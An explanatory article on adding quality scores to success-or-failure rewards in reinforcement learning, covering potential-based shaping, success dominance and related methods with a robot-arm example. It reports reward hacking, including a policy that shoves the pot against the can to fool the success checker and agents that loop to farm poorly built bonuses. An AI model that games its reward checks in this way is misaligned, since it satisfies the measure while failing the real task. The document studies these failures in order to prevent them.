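# Adding quality scores to a success-or-failure reward without changing which policy is best

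## Binary outcome rewards, quality scores and what can be preserved

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For many tasks, the simplest rule gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers often also want the program to succeed in a particular way, such as a robot reaching its goal without knocking things over, or a correct answer that is also concise. So they add a second score for quality, which is one form of reward shaping.

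Training now maximises the sum of the task reward and the second score, so a program can raise its total by improving on the second score while getting slightly worse at the task. Whether it does depends on the form and size of the second score and on how the training algorithm turns scores into changes to the program.

### A robot, a can and a pot

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on several tasks in *Prism-GRPO*. The running example will be one of these tasks, Move Can Pot. A can and a pot sit on a cluttered table, and the arm's written instruction is to lift the can and set it down beside the pot. A neural network controls the arm, using camera images and the instruction to produce motor commands.

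At each step $t$, the network observes a state $s_t$ (the images and the instruction) and picks an action $a_t$ (a command to the arm). It picks actions according to a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the same starting scene can lead to different attempts. A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete attempt. When it ends, a checker examines the table and sets the outcome reward $y(\tau)$ to 1 if the can is upright in the target region beside the pot and the arm has released it, and to 0 otherwise.

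In general a trajectory can collect rewards at many steps, and their total is its return. Here there is one number per attempt, so return and reward coincide. What training tries to raise is the expected return, the average over all the scenes and trajectories the policy might meet. For a reward of 0 or 1 that average is simply the success rate:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[y(\tau)].$$

A policy with the highest attainable $J$ is task-optimal. This value may be well below 1, since some scenes may be unsolvable for every policy the network can represent.

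Nobody can compute the best $\theta$ directly, so training climbs towards it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the success rate fastest, and policy-gradient methods estimate it from sampled attempts, using the identity

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,y(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

A policy gradient update makes the actions in an attempt more likely, in proportion to the attempt's reward. Most methods first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of other attempts, and call the result the advantage. The update then makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

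Now the second score. Deng and colleagues measure how roughly the arm behaved by the hardest knock it gave to anything other than the can. If $I(\tau)$ is the peak impulse (force times duration, in newton-seconds) of those unwanted contacts, the quality score on Move Can Pot is

$$q(\tau) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{I(\tau)}{6}\right).$$

An attempt that touches nothing but the can scores 1, and any knock of 6 newton-seconds or more scores 0. The 6 came from watching the robot before reinforcement learning began: Deng and colleagues ran the starting policy on 256 scenes and put the cut-off where gentle grazes gave way to a tail of slams. The mean quality $Q(\theta)$ is the expected value of $q$, just as $J$ is the expected value of $y$. The shaped reward adds the two scores, with a positive weight $\lambda$ on quality:

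$$R(\tau) = y(\tau) + \lambda\, q(\tau).$$

With their default weight of 0.2, four invented attempts would score as follows.

| Attempt | Peak impulse (N s) | $y$ | $q$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the can, touches nothing else | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Places the can, clips the pot on the way | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Drops the can, touches nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slams into the pot, drops the can | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

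Besides the contact score, Deng and colleagues tried quality scores based on jerky commands, the number of unwanted contacts, how often the joints reversed direction, and a vision-language model's assessment of the attempt from eight frames.

The same notation covers a language model answering questions whose answers can be checked. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and a trajectory is the complete answer. The checker compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the code against tests. Quality might be brevity, or how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A good $q$ is probably harder to find here than for a robot, whose collisions the simulator logs. Deng and colleagues point out that the quality of a chain of reasoning is hard to measure directly.

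### Why developers add a second score

One reason is that pass-or-fail scoring gives a careless success the same reward as a clean one. This caused problems on Move Can Pot, where the checker tests only the final arrangement, so the arm can succeed by leaving the can where it is and shoving the pot up against it. Deng and colleagues call this a shove-cheat and count one whenever a successful attempt displaces the pot by at least 10 centimetres. Across five training runs on the success reward alone, the shove-cheat rate ranged from 0.7% to 7.0%. With the quality score added, it stayed between 0.6% and 1.3%, because hitting the pot is an unwanted contact and lowers the quality score.

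A second score doesn't give this protection if it measures the wrong thing. Deng and colleagues also tested RL-ZVP, a method from language-model training that bases its extra signal on how uncertain the network was at each step and ignores what the arm did to the table. Its shove-cheat rate was as high as 20%.

The shortcut matters because it fails on hardware. A hard push sends the pot unrealistically far in simulation but barely moves it on a real table. Deng and colleagues ran 25 trials per method on a physical arm. They deliberately picked the versions most prone to shoving among those with similar simulated success. RL-ZVP tried the shove five times, the success-only policy once, and the policy with the contact score never. The difference between one attempt and none in 25 trials is too small to separate the last two policies, and Deng and colleagues are equally cautious about the counts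 of clean successes (six with the contact score, four without), so the simulated rates are better evidence.

The other reason for adding a score is to speed up training. If every attempt in a batch fails, every $y$ is 0 and the estimated gradient is zero. If every attempt succeeds, each $y$ equals the average, so subtracting the baseline also gives zero. This problem is worst in group-relative training, where the algorithm compares each attempt only with others at the same task instance. Deng and colleagues use groups of eight. If a policy succeeds one time in ten, the chance that all eight attempts have the same outcome is $0.9^8 + 0.1^8$, or about 43%. Such a group contributes nothing to the gradient, and the usual practice is to discard it and simulate another.

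On a two-armed task called Lift Pot, success-only training discarded 70% of its earliest batches and about 20% for the rest of the run. Training with the quality score discarded almost none at first and around 14% later, because eight flawless successes still get the same score. Simulation takes up most of the training time, so discarding fewer batches is useful. Across four tasks, training with the quality score matched the peak success of success-only training with 22% to 56% fewer simulated attempts.

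A developer who objects to the shoving wants the score to change which policy is best, while one who only wants a faster signal would be happy with a score that left the final policy unchanged.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) is the standard cautionary example. A program had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The goal was so far away that the program would seldom have reached it by accident, so the first experiments rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

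Klassen (2016) illustrates the mistake with a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed things up, the designer adds 3 points to every move toward the goal except the last. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this forever, and with enough repetitions it gains more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

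Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular cancelling structure, based on a potential function. Their remedy is to use bonuses with that structure, but people still balance rewards by hand. The bicycle controller in *CycleRL* (2026) receives a constant reward for every moment it stays upright, and its designers had to weight the rewards for speed and heading more heavily to keep the policy from learning to stand still.

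The robot's quality score differs from the 1998 bicycle bonus in two ways. It describes how the arm moved, whereas the bicycle's bonus rewarded apparent progress. It also counts only once per attempt and can never exceed $\lambda$, so the robot can't keep adding to it by repeating a movement, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. There are still other unintended ways to get a high score, and identifying them requires defining exactly what the added score should leave unchanged.

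### Four things to keep

(a) A shaped reward can preserve the ranking of attempts. It has success dominance if every successful trajectory scores higher than every failed one: $R(\tau) > R(\tau')$ whenever $y(\tau) = 1$ and $y(\tau') = 0$. The reward used in the table has this property because its worst possible success scores 1 and its best possible failure scores 0.2. The reward in Klassen's bicycle example lacks it, because a long enough ride that never arrives outscores one that arrives.

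(b) The best policy can be preserved exactly or one way. Exact preservation, called policy invariance, means that the shaped reward and the outcome reward have the same optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that have this property in a given task. One-way preservation requires only that every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is also task-optimal, so some task-optimal policies may no longer be optimal under the shaped reward. Suppose two policies both place the can every time, but one always clips the pot. The outcome reward scores them equally, while the shaped reward prefers the one that doesn't. This breaks invariance, but it is what a developer with a real preference about quality wants, so one-way preservation is the right target for them.

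(c) The ranking of all policies is preserved if the shaped reward puts any two policies in the same order as their success rates do, including policies far from the best. This is stronger than exact invariance, which constrains only the top of the ranking. It matters because training usually stops short of the optimum, and a developer comparing two half-trained policies would like the higher shaped reward to mean the higher success rate. In its strict form, (c) is incompatible with the reason for adding a quality score, which is to separate policies that succeed equally often. A weaker requirement is that the score should break ties in $J$ but never reverse a difference. Even that is hard to meet, because two policies can differ greatly in quality when their success rates are only slightly different.

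(d) Progress at each update means that each small training step on the shaped reward also raises $J$. The first three properties concern how the shaped reward ranks policies, while this one concerns the path training takes. Training follows $\nabla J + \lambda \nabla Q$ rather than $\nabla J$, and the added term can raise or lower $J$. The gradients align if $\langle \nabla J, \nabla Q \rangle \ge 0$, which means that a small step towards higher quality does not, to first order, reduce success.

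Checking (a) takes one line of arithmetic, but none of the rest follows from it. Suppose the arm can do Move Can Pot in two ways. The bold way places the can 60% of the time and always hits the pot hard, so $q = 0$. The careful way touches only the can, so $q = 1$, but it is slower and runs out of time more often, so it succeeds only 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, every success still outscores every failure. But the average reward is 0.6 for the bold way and $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ for the careful way, so the careful way scores higher even though it succeeds less often.

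If those are the only two ways available, the shaped reward's only optimal policy is the wrong one, so (b) fails even in its one-way form. The shaped reward also reverses the order of the two policies, so (c) fails. For (d), let the policy choose the careful way with probability $x$. Its success rate is $0.6 - 0.1x$ and its expected shaped reward is $0.6 + 0.1x$, so every update that raises the expected shaped reward lowers the success rate.

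This happens because success dominance compares finished attempts, while a policy can only choose between probabilities of different outcomes. Choosing the careful way means accepting a somewhat lower chance of success in return for a guaranteed 0.2, not swapping a success for a tidy failure. The problem would not arise if the careful way also succeeded more often, and Deng and colleagues intended their method for robot tasks where cleaner attempts do tend to succeed.

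The order in which a designer faces the four questions differs from their order of strength. The designer first chooses the form of the score, which depends on its purpose. If the score is only meant to speed up learning, a bonus that cancels out over the whole attempt can keep (b) exactly and (c) as well. If the score is meant to change behaviour, exact invariance is ruled out, and the next step is to bound the score and settle (a), which requires only the range of $q$ and the value of $\lambda$. One-way preservation comes after that and is harder, because it depends on the trade-off between success and quality among the available policies, which is a property of the task and not of the reward formula. Question (d) arises only once an algorithm starts using scores to update the policy. Its answer can change as the policy changes, so a check made before training may not hold halfway through.

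## Adding guidance that cancels out: potential-based shaping

A designer who wants faster training but no change in how the finished policy behaves can use the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell. These bonuses don't change which policies are best, even if the designer's idea of progress is wrong. The learner gets the bonus when it reaches a promising state and loses it when it leaves.

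The designer starts with a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number. On Move Can Pot it might estimate how close the can is to its target. Each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step the learner has to wait for it. The success rate $J$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. Over an attempt of $T$ steps the extra rewards add up to

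$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice in the total, with a plus sign for arriving in the state and a minus sign for leaving it, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, shaping changes the total by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy can't affect because it doesn't choose the starting state.

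The same sum, started partway through an attempt, shows what happens to individual choices. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action available in $s$ loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that this identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

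Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected reward by the same amount, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$, so it keeps exactly the same best policies (b) and the same ranking of all policies (c). That amount doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the exact gradient is also unchanged (d). Shaping can, however, break success dominance (a). If $\Phi(s_0)$ is 3 in an easy scene and 0 in a hard one, a success in the easy scene totals $1 - 3 = -2$ and a failure in the hard scene totals 0. This is harmless because no policy can choose its starting scene, and between attempts at the same scene, a success still scores exactly 1 more than a failure.

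### Three steps with a can

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the potential on Move Can Pot takes these invented values: 0.2 while the can is where it started, 0.5 while the arm grips it, 0.8 while the arm holds it over the target, and 0 once the attempt is over. One attempt succeeds and another fumbles the can.

| Step | Successful attempt | $F$ | Failed attempt | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grips the can | +0.3 | Grips the can | +0.3 |
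| 2 | Carries it over the target | +0.3 | Drops it back where it stood | −0.3 |
| 3 | Sets it down, attempt ends | −0.8 | Runs out of time, attempt ends | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.2 | | −0.2 |

Adding the outcome reward gives 0.8 for the success and −0.2 for the failure. The arm receives 0.3 for gripping at step 1, long before the checker runs, but later shaping rewards cancel this gain.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three discounted terms of the successful attempt are 0.25, 0.198 and −0.648, which again sum to −0.2. If a designer discounts rewards but leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula, adding the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the arm gains 0.3 for gripping the can and loses only $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ for dropping it one step later. The arm gains 0.03 each time it grips and drops the can, so it is rewarded for repeating the loop, like the bicycle that rode in circles.

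Klassen repairs the bicycle example in the same way. The four positions along the row get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a move forward still earns an extra 3 points, but a move back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as without shaping.

How much the bonus helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$, the expected return of an optimal policy from $s$. The expected immediate reward of an action, bonus included, is then $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the learner only has to look one step ahead. Knowing $V^*$ would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate may still help. Ng, Harada and Russell tried two potentials in a grid world where a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The first was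 $-d(s)/0.8$, where $d(s)$ is the distance from $s$ to the goal, and the second was half of that.

### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, potential-based bonuses are the only ones that are safe in every environment. For any other bonus, there is some environment and some task reward for which adding it makes a suboptimal policy score highest. A different bonus may well be harmless in one particular task, though the theorem doesn't help a designer determine whether it is. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns that people sometimes misread the result as proof that every useful bonus must be potential-based.

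Skalse and colleagues worked out what is harmless in a given task. Under the exact condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a new reward $R'$ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ was optimal under the old reward. ($\Psi$ plays the part of the new optimal value.) This allows much more than potentials do. If no optimal policy ever slams into the pot, for example, a fine for slamming passes the test with $\Psi = V^*$, and the fine can be as large as the designer likes. The catch is that the condition refers to the optimal actions, so in general the designer must know the solution before checking the bonus. A potential needs no such knowledge, which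 is why it remains the default.

### The end of the attempt

Everything so far has relied on the potential being zero at the end. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks away by itself as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. An attempt that stops after finitely many steps leaves the term standing. With $\gamma = 1$ the bonuses then add up to

$$\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

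and the first term is simply a prize for the state in which the attempt finished.

This makes it easy to write a quality bonus that looks potential-based but isn't. Let $I_t$ be the hardest unwanted knock the arm has given so far, and set $\Phi = 0.2\,(1 - I_t/6)$, with a floor of zero. $\Phi$ starts at 0.2 and falls whenever the arm hits something harder than before. If the designer adds only the differences in $\Phi$, they total $0.2\,q(\tau) - 0.2$. Added to $y$, this gives the reward $y + 0.2q$ from the running example, minus a constant. It therefore has the same flaw of favoring the careful way of moving the can over the bold way, which succeeds more often.

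Setting the potential to zero at the end subtracts a final $0.2\,q(\tau)$ from the reward. An arm that touches nothing loses 0.2 when the attempt ends. An arm that clips the pot at 3 newton-seconds loses 0.1 at contact and 0.1 at the end. The arm gets an immediate signal about the knock, but the total loss is 0.2 either way, so the shaping gives it no incentive to avoid the knock.

Grześ (2017) showed that a learner trained without this condition can settle on a different solution, as Bahrpeyma recounts. A designer who writes $\Phi$ by hand can set its last value to zero in a line of code, but a learned potential may not be zero there unless the designer forces it to be. Strictly, the cancellation requires only that the leftover term not depend on the actions. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal keeps a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is no discounting and every completed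 ride ends at the same place.

For discounted tasks, Skalse and colleagues identify which changes to a reward preserve all comparisons between gambles over trajectories, where a gamble is any assignment of probabilities to complete attempts. The only permitted changes are multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding a potential-based term whose potential is equal at all starting states, and arbitrarily changing the reward on transitions that never happen. The new total for each attempt must therefore be a positive multiple of the old total plus a constant. For $y + \lambda q$ to qualify, $q$ must be constant across successes and constant across failures. An end-of-attempt quality score that distinguishes a gentle success from a rough one therefore changes some comparison, so it can't be rewritten as such a potential-based term.

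That leaves a gap, because the policies a network can represent produce only some of the possible gambles, and a given score might not change how those gambles are ranked. Skalse and colleagues left the exact conditions for preserving the ranking of policies to future work.

### Judges of unfinished text

A language model's state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so a potential can depend on anything in that text. For example, a second model could rate how likely a half-finished solution is to come out right, and each new line would earn a bonus equal to the change in that rating. Suppose the rating is 0.5 before the first line, 0.7 after it and 0.4 after the second, and the third line finishes the answer. The potential of the finished answer should be set to zero rather than rated by the second model, so the three bonuses are +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4.

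Potentials over histories also work for a robot whose network sees only the current images, because the terms cancel on every trajectory regardless of what the potential depends on. For example, the potential could depend on the hardest knock so far, which the images may not show. However, a value estimate based on the images alone can't predict the bonuses still to come. Bahrpeyma would state the guarantee only for policies over the full history, a restriction that makes no difference when the policy is a language model.

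A judge may also give the same text different scores on different occasions. Suppose it rates a partial solution 0.6 when the model arrives there and 0.4 when the next step begins. The model gains 0.6 and then loses only 0.4, so 0.2 is left over. Independent random errors of this kind average out over many attempts and only make training noisier. Systematic errors, which can arise if the two calls use different prompts, are worse because the model can learn to seek out text on which the two scores differ. Calling the judge once per state and using the stored score for both terms fixes this, because the score then cancels exactly, even if it is random.

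The same rule covers judges that improve during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the potential may change at every step, provided that the bonus takes the form

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

so that the version that rated a state on arrival also rates it on departure. Bahrpeyma works through what this means for algorithms that store old attempts and learn from them again. Recomputing only the arrival term with the newest judge breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the newest judge restores it, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each update of the judge, and the theorem doesn't cover how well training copes with that.

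*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies these ideas to an agent that follows a language model's plan. The language model breaks a task into subgoals such as "pick up the key" and estimates, as a score between 0 and 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal $g$. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ is that score times a constant $c$. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong at individual states without changing the optimal policies, but add that bad scores can slow learning without limit.

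The idea is sound, but the formula needs two repairs. The first concerns changes of subgoal. The formula sets the bonus to $\gamma\,\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, with the old subgoal $g$ in both terms. When the agent completes $g$ and moves to a new subgoal $g'$, the next bonus subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$ instead of $\Phi(s',g)$. If $\Phi$ is $c$ times the judge's score, and the judge scores the finished subgoal at 1 and the new one at 0.2, the agent keeps a surplus of $0.8c$, before discounting, at each switch. Using $g'$ in the first term removes the surplus.

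The other repair is to set the potential of the final state to zero. Hounwanou and colleagues check their result on a three-state problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, in which two moves forward earn 1 point and finish the task, while staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. One of their tests sets the potential to 1 everywhere, and the value they report, 0.71, is what results if the final state keeps that potential. The best policy stays the same in that test, but it would change if the potential were −10 everywhere, which their proposition also permits because it allows any bounded function. Each step would then earn a bonus of $-9 + 10 = 1$, so finishing the task would be worth 2.8 and staying at the start forever would be worth 9. Setting the final potential to zero would make finishing the better choice again.

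Hounwanou and colleagues did not test whether the scores speed up learning. They trained an agent on a small grid puzzle with a locked door, but set $c = 0$, which left out the scores. Scoring would have taken about two calls to a 14-billion-parameter model at every step, and they had only ordinary processors.

### When the learner can see the guidance at all

Whether a cancelling bonus has any effect depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Group-relative methods usually give each attempt a single advantage. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so (with $\gamma = 1$) every total contains the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average:

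$$\big(y_i - \Phi(s_0)\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - \Phi(s_0)\big) = y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j .$$

The policy therefore still learns nothing from eight failed attempts. The savings that Deng and colleagues reported came from a quality score that does not cancel, and no potential could have produced them in this kind of training.

A leftover can creep in here if the designer forms the bonus with a $\gamma$ below 1 and then adds up the rewards without discounting. Even with a final potential of zero, the total is then

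$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

With positive potentials, this penalizes the policy for every step it spends in a promising state. A language model would learn to write shorter answers, and the designer might never suspect that the judge was the cause.

Algorithms that credit each step separately do make use of the potential. A common choice is to credit an action with the rewards that come after it, $G_t$. Adding the bonus changes this to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, which means that the potential acts as a baseline. It doesn't change the gradient on average, because for any state

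$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\Phi(s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

Potential-based shaping can reduce the noise. If a scene is so easy that the arm succeeds nine times in ten, another success adds little information, and a potential of 0.9 would shrink its credit to 0.1. However, the credit must include all the later bonuses. If a designer rewards each line of a solution only for its own rise in the judge's rating, the credit omits the later bonuses that would cancel that rise, and the theorem no longer applies.

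Many algorithms already learn a value function that serves as such a baseline. A perfect one would make the potential redundant, since shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same $\Phi(s)$ and leaves the advantage $Q - V$ unchanged. The potential helps early in training, while the learned values are still poor. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, among learners that keep a table of Q-values, one that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with its Q-values set to $\Phi$. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically throughout training.

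So a potential is in effect a first guess at the value function, though the equivalence is less exact for neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, even though the constant should make no difference in theory. With a deep network, the potential's offset and scale are probably worth tuning.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

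Often the designer has advice about actions and not a rating of states, such as "push right here" or "don't grip from above". The obvious extension is a potential that depends on the action as well:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a).$$

The terms still cancel, but now $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so the amount subtracted can differ between actions in the same state. Suppose a gentle grip has a value of 0.6 and a fast grip 0.5, and the designer gives the gentle grip a potential of 0.3 and the fast one 0. The learner's values become 0.3 and 0.5, so it picks the fast grip. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designer also changes how the learner selects actions, so that it adds $\Phi(s,a)$ back before choosing.

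Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) tried to convert any reward-like advice into a potential. Their method learns $\Phi$ alongside the policy, as a value function whose reward is the negative of the advice. Once $\Phi$ has converged, the difference $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the original advice on average. They claimed that if $\Phi$ starts at zero, the learner can ignore the correction and pick the action with the highest shaped value.

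This can't be right in general. If the conversion works perfectly, the learner receives the raw advice as an added reward, as in the bicycle example. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) identifies the mistake in the proof. After the other terms cancel, the sum leaves the potential at the time the learner chooses its action, $\Phi_t(s,a)$, but the original proof used the initial potential, $\Phi_0(s,a)$. The two agree only for the first action of training.

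Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a grid of four squares, with an "expert" who rewarded every move away from the goal. The learner with the original method never settled on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. Adding $\Phi_t$ back at each choice fixed that. But with a good expert, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice, which defeated the method's purpose. Good advice keeps pushing $\Phi$ further below zero, so the value the learner adds back is more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. As a result, the learner undervalues the advised action.

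Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The learner separately estimates the task's Q-values and the long-run value of following the advice, then chooses the action with the best weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after every episode until it reaches zero. The advice then has no influence, so a learner that would have found the optimal policy by itself can still find it. With PIES, the learner overcame the bad expert's advice on the four-square grid. PIES also sped up learning with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task.

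The guarantee depends on enough training time and exploration remaining after the advice has gone. The constant $C$ also needs careful tuning, because the best value depended on the expert. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues did best with $C = 5$ for the bad expert and $C = 50$ for the good one. A designer who already knew which kind of expert they had would have little need for protection from bad advice.

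### Bonuses with repayment

Another family of methods adds an arbitrary bonus to the reward and subtracts it again before the attempt ends. These methods were originally used with curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states and can distract it from the task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe two such methods from their earlier work. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) gives every bonus as it arises and subtracts the accumulated sum at the last step, adjusted for discounting. Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer spread the subtractions out, for example by subtracting each bonus a fixed number of steps after giving it. With a delay of zero, each bonus cancels immediately, and with a delay as long as the attempt, GRM becomes PBIM.

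Both methods preserve the optimal policies exactly if every attempt at the task ends and no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. The agent's remaining choices then can't change the total still to be deducted for earlier bonuses. GRM also requires that the deductions for each bonus add up to exactly that bonus, and that none comes before it.

PBIM and GRM reduce a quality score to zero if it arrives only at the end of an attempt, because they have to subtract it at the same step the agent receives it. They are therefore useful only if the designer can measure quality during the attempt.

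These methods may also work poorly on hard tasks. Forbes and colleagues tried PIES, PBIM and GRM on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents need a curiosity bonus to find any. None of the three did better than the unmodified bonus. Forbes and colleagues think the cancelling is partly responsible, because it stops the total bonus from depending on what the agent does.

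Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), interferes with a bonus only when the bonus would change which actions are optimal. Write $V_E$ for the best expected task reward from the current state and $Q_E$ for the best the agent can still expect after a particular action. Let $V_I$ be the largest total bonus that an agent can collect from here while acting optimally for the task, and $V_I(s')$ the same quantity from the next state. If an action is suboptimal for the task and would earn a bonus $F$, ADOPS adds the correction

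$$F_2 = \min\big(0,\; V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. The correction is zero if the action would remain inferior anyway, and otherwise trims the bonus until the action is just barely inferior.

For example, if the arm makes a single choice between the bold and careful ways of moving the can, the bold way's success rate gives $V_E = 0.6$, and $V_I = 0$ because it earns no bonus. The careful way has $Q_E = 0.5$ and $F = 0.2$. The correction is $0.1 - 0.2 - \epsilon$, which cuts the bonus from 0.2 to just under 0.1. The careful way now totals slightly less than 0.6, so the bold way scores higher, as it should.

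This ideal version uses the optimal values, which are unknown during training. In practice, ADOPS uses the learner's current estimates instead, and the guarantee then depends on the assumption that the algorithm runs only stable policies once training has converged. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS outperformed the plain curiosity bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, where the cancelling methods had not.

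ADOPS applies a second rule to actions that are optimal for the task, raising the bonus of any that would otherwise score lower than another optimal action. If the careful way also succeeded 60% of the time, it would get its bonus of 0.2, and ADOPS would give the bold way 0.2 as well to keep their scores equal. Exact invariance requires this, but it removes the preference for gentle handling that led Deng and colleagues to measure collisions. In this one-choice example, the designer could keep only the first rule. The careful way would then score higher than the bold way if it succeeded as often, and lower if it succeeded less often.

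## Keeping every success above every failure

A designer who prefers gentle successes can't use bonuses that cancel out by the end of an attempt, because the total reward has to reflect that preference. The usual safeguard is to make the quality score too small to compensate for a failure. Deng and colleagues built their method, Prism-GRPO, on this rule. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a standard training algorithm, and "prism" refers to separating attempts with identical outcomes by quality. The method uses the reward from the running example, $R = y + \lambda q$, with $0 < \lambda < 1$. Failures then score in $[0, \lambda]$ and successes in $[1, 1+\lambda]$, so every success scores higher than every failure.

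### Adding up the ranges

Rewards in practice often have several secondary scores, such as contact, smoothness and format. Suppose a success earns $M$ points, and score $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$. The worst possible success totals $M + \sum_i \lambda_i a_i$ and the best possible failure totals $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$, so success dominance holds whenever

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(b_i - a_i) < M.$$

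Only the widths of the score ranges matter, so a penalty between −1 and 0 uses as much of the margin between success and failure as a bonus between 0 and 1. The rule is stricter than necessary if the scores can't all reach their extremes together.

It is easy to give format scores too much weight. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1, which keeps every correct answer above every wrong one. The reward in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) adds 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the required layout, so a wrong answer in that layout ties with a correct answer in any other.

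The reward in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) barely keeps every success above every failure. The method estimates whether short or long answers to a question are more often right. It then subtracts $L/L_{\max}$, the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum, if short answers do better, and adds it if long answers do. When short answers do better, a correct answer of maximum length scores 0 and a wrong answer of a single token scores $-1/L_{\max}$. Success dominance holds, but with a maximum of 8,000 tokens the gap is 0.000125, which is too small to noticeably affect training.

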